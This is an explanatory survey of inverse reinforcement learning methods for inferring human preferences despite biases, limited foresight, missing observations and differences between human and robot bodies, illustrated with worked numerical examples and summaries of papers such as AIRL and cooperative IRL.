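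Suppose a man can eat biscuits, which give him a reward of 6 immediately, or fruit, which gives him a reward of 10 an hour later. He uses a simple form of hyperbolic discounting, dividing each reward by one plus the delay in hours. In front of the cupboard, biscuits are worth 6 and fruit is worth 10/2 = 5, so he eats biscuits. If he decides five hours earlier, in the shop, biscuits are worth 6/6 = 1 and fruit is worth 10/7 = 1.43, so he buys fruit.

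A noisily rational model with an ordinary discount rate cannot explain this reversal, because waiting shrinks both rewards by the same factor. It has to treat either the shopping or the eating as noise. If he makes both choices equally often, the learner might infer that he is almost indifferent. A learner that models hyperbolic discounting can infer that he gets more from fruit and predict when he will eat biscuits anyway.

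The additional information comes from psychological experiments, but the model also makes the normative assumption that the man knows what he wants in the shop and is making a mistake at the cupboard. Experiments can show that people reverse their choices, but not whether either choice is a mistake, since he may really prefer biscuits when they are close.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models a different limit, which is that people plan only so far ahead, and how far depends on the situation. The method learns one reward function and several policies, each of which accounts for a different number of future steps. Another network then weights the policies according to the situation.

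The method was tested on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The action it predicted as most likely matched the person's in 64.7% of cases on the road and 71.8% on the highway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method. This doesn't show that the method infers people's preferences more accurately, since another combination of reward and foresight could predict the same actions. The inferred reward was also consistent with the standard method's, so the improvement probably came mostly from modelling more accurately how people choose.

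A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which someone has to risk falling into a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their choice does not reveal the preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer. This helps only if the learner knows about the bias, because otherwise the learner may infer that the person doesn't mind falling in.

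Difficult decisions can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies single yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, in which the person trades one type of mistake against another. Suppose the man throws a jar away whenever he thinks the chance of a crack is above 20%. At that threshold, the risks of the two mistakes balance, so he must consider keeping a cracked jar four times as bad as wasting a good one (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If every jar were obviously cracked or sound, his decisions would not reveal this ratio. The paper proves that more uncertainty makes the preference easier to identify, and that the person does not have to decide optimally. It avoids the general impossibility by studying a much narrower kind of decision, in which the only unknown preference is the trade-off between two mistakes.

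### Learning the errors from people whose goals are known

A list of known biases will always be incomplete, and real people have many of them at once. A robot can instead learn people's biases from how they behave when their goals are already known. One of the two algorithms in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to predict people's policies from their known reward functions. Given a new person's policy, the algorithm then adjusts a guessed reward until the network predicts that policy.

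Their other algorithm does not use known rewards. It starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit the observed behaviour, so it assumes that people are not very far from noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this a promising first attempt. The algorithm that uses known rewards works only on small problems in which a computer can list every state.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, skip the model of the person and train a network to go directly from behaviour to reward. The training data cover many tasks. For each task, there are recordings of behaviour and a separate set of states with known rewards. One part of the network, f, summarises the recordings τ₁ to τₙ, and another part, g, uses this summary to predict the reward in any state s. Training minimises the average of

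( g(s, f(τ₁, …, τₙ)) − r(s) )²

where r(s) is the known reward. The recordings can also show gestures, since nothing in the method requires people to attempt the task.

In the brow-wipe example, suppose a tenth of the people in the training data value a wipe at half a unit, the rest lose a unit by it, and all of them choose with β = 2. Minimising squared error makes the network predict the average reward among people who behaved in the same way. After one wipe that is 0.41 × 0.5 − 0.59 × 1, or about −0.4, and after two wipes it is about 0.2. The network therefore reproduces the Bayesian calculation without being given the prior or the value of β. If the data also included people who wipe out of habit, the prediction would weight them correctly too.

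Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, this approach makes the best possible inference on average. They report nearly perfect results on the 2019 benchmark of suboptimal behaviour. In simulated robot-arm tasks, the method inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

The guarantee holds only if the new people behave like those in the training data. A network trained on volunteers in a cool laboratory, where a wipe is usually a nervous habit, would probably misinterpret the same wipe in a hot kitchen.

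Someone also has to supply the known rewards. A researcher can ask people to open a jar and label every state in which the lid is off. Labelling how much each person minds sweating is much harder, because nobody assigned them that preference. If the researcher labels wiping away sweat as worthless, the network will learn that it is, and the normative assumption will be in the labels instead of the choice model.

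### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. Someone choosing films may try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers, and an observer that gave all of those choices equal weight would misjudge their preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from actions alone while the person is still finding out what is good for them.

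One of the two kinds of person considered is a no-regret learner, whose average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can do well by assuming that this person's latest action is their favourite. In the simplest setting, where the same choice repeats, acting on this guess loses at most one unit more in total than the person loses while learning.

No method can reliably infer how much a no-regret learner values options other than the one they settle on. If a man tries tapping a lid a few times and then always twists it, his behaviour does not show whether tapping was slightly slower or hurt his wrist.

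The other kind of person also learns the true values over time but keeps choosing in a noisily rational way. How often they still make mistakes shows how strong their preferences are. If the man ends up twisting 73% of the time and tapping 27%, and his β is 2, twisting must be better by about half a unit, because ln(0.73 / 0.27) / 2 ≈ 0.5. Early mistakes lose their influence as the record grows. Twenty bad choices at the start make up a fifth of the record after 100 jars and 2% after 1,000.

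Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that estimating the reward from choice frequencies works for a noisily rational learner. They only conjecture that an observer can also closely match the learner's choice probabilities, or be guaranteed to find the best action.

This approach also uses the order of the choices, and it assumes that people eventually come to act on what is good for them. That assumption suits a man who is still learning to open jars, but not a habit that never fades. If he still rubs his hands before opening the thousandth jar, the observer will conclude that he has learned to like rubbing them.

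## Inferring preferences across different bodies

A learner that is wrong about what a person's body can do or feel can misjudge that person's preferences, even if the person has no bad habits and makes no mistakes. Robots are especially prone to this error because their own arms and sensors are a poor guide to a human's.

### A limit mistaken for a wish

A man carries four plates to the table in two trips because he can hold only two at a time. A robot that doesn't account for this limit may infer that he prefers making two trips.

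In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study what happens when a learner is wrong about a person's choice set, the options the person could have taken. Their learner models the person as noisily rational, so it compares each choice with every option in its assumed set. Including an option the person never had can therefore distort the inference.

The invented example of the plates shows how much this can matter. Each extra trip either lowers or raises the man's reward by one unit. His rationality β is 2, and the learner starts with a 10% probability that he likes trips. It then observes him make two trips.

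| Options the learner thinks he had | Probability that he likes trips |
|---|---|
| One or two trips | 45% |
| One, two, three or four trips | 1.5% |
| Two, three or four trips (the truth) | 0.2% |

In the first row, two trips is the worst option for someone who dislikes walking, so the learner gives more weight to the possibility that he enjoys trips. More dinners make the mistake worse, raising the probability that he enjoys them to 86% after the second and 98% after the third. A robot strong enough to carry all four plates at once would then make a needless second trip to please him. In the other two rows, the learner takes into account that someone who enjoyed trips could have made four.

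Freedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations where a person chose a route across a grid to a goal, past patches of lava. The largest errors arose when the learner assumed the person could take a better route than any actually available and also overlooked some of the person's real options, as in the first row. The worst loss was then about ten times the worst loss when the learner had only added options, as in the second row. In the extreme case, the learner inferred the opposite of the true preference. But the median loss was zero for every type of error, so a wrong choice set often did no harm. They also prove that errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and each set is equally likely to be mistaken for the other. A carrying limit doesn't meet the first condition, because the man would make one trip if he could.

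Attention can also be limited. In their main example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never notices the cheaper ones, and the robot concludes that she likes flashy packets.

If a person does something the learner had ruled out as impossible, the learner can detect that its choice set is wrong and fall back on a safe policy. It can't detect the error this way with the man carrying plates, because two trips were on every list of options. Varying the task would help. If he carries two plates in one trip when he could have carried them one at a time, that is evidence against his liking trips, and in the example it exactly cancels the evidence from one of the four-plate dinners.

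### Reasons that the record leaves out

The man with the jar might wipe his brow only when sweat runs into his eyes. If the recording doesn't capture the sweat, he will seem to act differently in the same situation.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) describes a medical version. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Ordinary IRL would rate B as better and treat a quarter of the decisions as mistakes. Every decision could equally have been right, with the reason missing from the data. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, so the method assumes that the doctors were nearly optimal and quantifies how much information must be missing for that to be true.

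In outline, it solves

minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖, subject to (mismatch with the recorded actions) ≤ ζ

where zₙ stands for everything missing from recording n, and ζ is the mismatch that the researchers are willing to accept. Although the paper describes this as the smallest change to the observations, the algorithm actually changes the reward. It first fits one reward function to all the recordings with every zₙ at zero. It then freezes that function and looks for the smallest bonuses and penalties, specific to each recording and to particular regions of the recorded states, that make the remaining actions look nearly optimal. With ten jar recordings, the shared reward might favour unscrewing throughout, and the two recordings with a brow wipe would each need a bonus for wiping.

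The table shows some of the results. For navigation, the accuracy figures cover only the places where the hidden information affects the decision.

| Data | What the learner could see | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with zₙ | Average size of zₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated navigation | Position, with one hidden yes-or-no fact | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Simulated navigation | Position, with two hidden yes-or-no facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
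| Simulated cancer treatment | All but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care records | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care records | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The improvement in accuracy means little by itself, because the method fits each zₙ to the same actions it then has to match. The sizes are more informative because, within each kind of data, they grow as the researchers hide more of what the decisions depended on. Adding intensive care measurements that barely predicted treatment hardly changed the size (13.56 against 13.66), so the size doesn't depend only on the number of missing columns.

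The method cannot identify the missing information or establish whether any was missing. The 5.63 that remains with all the intensive care features included could reflect what doctors saw at the bedside or mistakes they made. Similarly, a man who sometimes wipes his brow out of nervousness would look like a man with unrecorded sweat in his eyes. The approach might help in choosing sensors for a robot. If recording the room temperature made the brow-wipe bonuses much smaller, heat would be a likely reason for the wiping. This is an analogy from medical data, as Benac and colleagues did not test the method on a robot or on physical demonstrations.

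### A reward that works in only one body

People infer preferences partly to predict behaviour in circumstances that nobody has observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where new cars have long been taxed so heavily that there is little history from which to predict the effect of a lower tax. Economists instead inferred car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then simulated their choices under different tax rates. Giving an inferred reward to a robot is a similar step, but the body changes instead of the tax.

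Reward functions that explain the same behaviour in one body can produce different behaviour in another. One source of this ambiguity is reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, as in the dry-brow example, and leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this guarantee no longer holds in a different body if the learner stores the reward by state and action. The stored number then includes Φ for the state that the action led to in the demonstrator's body, and the same action may lead to a different state in the robot's.

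Suppose a man gets 10 units when a lid comes off, and each step of delay reduces the value by a tenth. Twisting by hand takes one step and is worth 10. Fitting a rubber strap and pulling it takes two steps, so it is worth 9. A learner could store how far each action falls short of the best one, which is 0 for twisting, −1 for fitting the strap and 0 for pulling it. This is a valid shaped reward, and it explains the man's behaviour perfectly. But if a robot whose fingers slip on the lid uses this reward, twisting forever earns 0 and using the strap earns −1, so the robot twists forever. With the man's original reward, it would have used the strap.

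Fu and colleagues try to separate the reward from the shaping. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator and a second network to tell the two apart. The second network has to base its judgement on

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

together with how likely the policy was to take the action. The function g can depend only on the current state, and h is there to absorb the shaping. After training, the engineer keeps g, discards h, and trains a new policy for the new body with g as its reward.

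They prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant under four conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, each action must have a single certain result, and the demonstrator must be close to optimal in a specific, noisy sense. Finally, every state must connect to every other through a chain of linked states, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. A task that strictly alternates between two stages would fail the last condition, because no state can lead in one step to states from both stages.

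One of their theorems is also stated for random outcomes, but its proof doesn't seem to cover them. The proof requires Φ to have the same value in every state that can follow a given state. When outcomes are random, the equations fix only the average of Φ for each action, so individual values can differ.

The experiment closest to a change of body used a simulated four-legged "ant". Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) inferred a reward from an ant that ran normally, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on the inferred reward turned the ant to face forwards and crawled on the two working legs, scoring 130.3 on average. Copying the original policy directly scored −58.8, and the ant did not move forward. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, well above the policy trained on the inferred reward. In a separate test with a small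 simulated maze, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal after the walls moved.

Restricting the reward to states can also be a disadvantage. When a simulated running robot kept its original body, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, probably because the true reward in that task also depends on how the robot moves. People may also have preferences about how they move. If a man twists a jar lid slowly to spare a sore wrist, and the record doesn't include his wrist, a state-only learner has to attribute the slowness to something about the jar.

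Later theory suggests that restrictions of this kind are hard to avoid. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a second ambiguity besides shaping. If a reward can depend on what happens next, a learner can raise it for one possible outcome of an action and lower it for another without changing the average. The learner can also assign any reward to an outcome that never occurs. For example, if a man is too weak to shatter a jar, his demonstrations don't show how much he would mind if it shattered, which matters for a robot strong enough to shatter it.

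Even small differences between bodies can matter. Suppose that when the man twists hard, he opens the jar 90% of the time and spills the contents 10% of the time. A learner could subtract 1,000 from the reward for opening and add 9,000 to the reward for spilling without changing his average reward. For a robot that spills 11% of the time, the same change adds 100 units to the reward for a hard twist, on average (0.11 × 9,000 − 0.89 × 1,000).

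Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is a general problem. If actions have even slightly different results for the robot than for the person, even in only one state, some rewards that explain the person's behaviour equally well are as far apart as possible for the robot (a distance of 1 on their scale). The result holds whether the person is modelled as perfectly rational, as noisily rational, or with the choice model behind AIRL. It also applies when the robot discounts future rewards at a different rate from the person.

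This is a worst case, and it doesn't contradict the guarantee for AIRL. Skalse and Abate allow rewards to depend on the state, the action and the next state, whereas the guarantee for AIRL assumes that the person cares only about states. This assumption resembles matching effects instead of actions. The guarantee depends mostly on it, and watching one person in one body cannot confirm it. Observing several environments can again reduce the ambiguity. For the jar, that might mean watching the same man with wet hands or with one arm in a sling.

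### Wanting someone else to have coffee

Even if a robot infers a person's reward correctly, it should not always adopt it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and infers a desire for coffee. The robot should want the person to have coffee, not want coffee for itself. This distinction hardly matters when the task is to open a jar, because the goal is the same whoever wants the jar open. It matters when the preference concerns the person's own body, such as wanting to drink or to wipe a sweaty brow.

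Their solution is to describe the situation as a game for two players, a human H and a robot R. At every step, both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ describes the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ. Because the robot's reward is the human's, a cup of coffee counts for the robot only when it benefits the human. The robot also has a reason to find out what θ is, and the human has a reason to teach it.

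This changes what counts as a good demonstration. Ordinary IRL assumes the person does the task as well as possible, as if nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would also explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best teacher sometimes departs from expert behaviour, using an example in which a human and a robot have different abilities. The human can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51, but the robot is not given these values and initially treats every split of value between paperclips and staples as equally likely.

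| The human makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

An expert would make two staples, and the robot would conclude that staples are clearly better. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 units and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. Making one of each is worthwhile whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

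The difference in abilities is essential here. If the robot had the same three options as the human, making one of each would never beat the better of the two extremes, and the human would have no reason to signal a near tie. Expert behaviour shows which option is best for the expert's body, but the robot faces a trade-off that the expert doesn't. The theorem proves only that such cases exist, not how common they are.

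A simulated test suggests that the effect isn't limited to this example. On a grid with several areas of high reward, an expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, while an instructive one visited other good areas too. Over 500 random reward functions, the instructive demonstrations led the robot to better estimates and better behaviour. An algorithm generated these demonstrations using information about how the robot would learn, so the test doesn't show that people would teach this way, or that a physical robot would benefit if they did. The robot also learned best when it assumed the teacher was moderately rational. If it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it assumed perfect behaviour, many different preferences led it to predict the same path.

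The game makes the strong assumptions that the human knows their own preferences, that these don't change, and that both players start with the same beliefs about what they might be. It also assumes that each player sees the full state of the world and everything the other does. To play the best pair of strategies, the two must agree in advance on how to interpret each other, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible with real people. Without such an agreement, a robot that expects the human to simply do the task well could read too much into a detour meant to teach it something. If it expects to be taught, it could treat an incidental movement, such as the human wiping their brow, as part of the lesson.

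*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. It also presents a much faster way to compute solutions, which makes it possible to solve larger problems. The human still teaches the robot in these larger problems.

The game lists the human's possible actions separately from the robot's, so the human's list can reflect limits such as being able to carry only two plates at once. But an engineer still has to write that list. If it includes carrying four plates at once, the robot can mistake the man's two trips for a preference, or even for a lesson in how he wants the table set.
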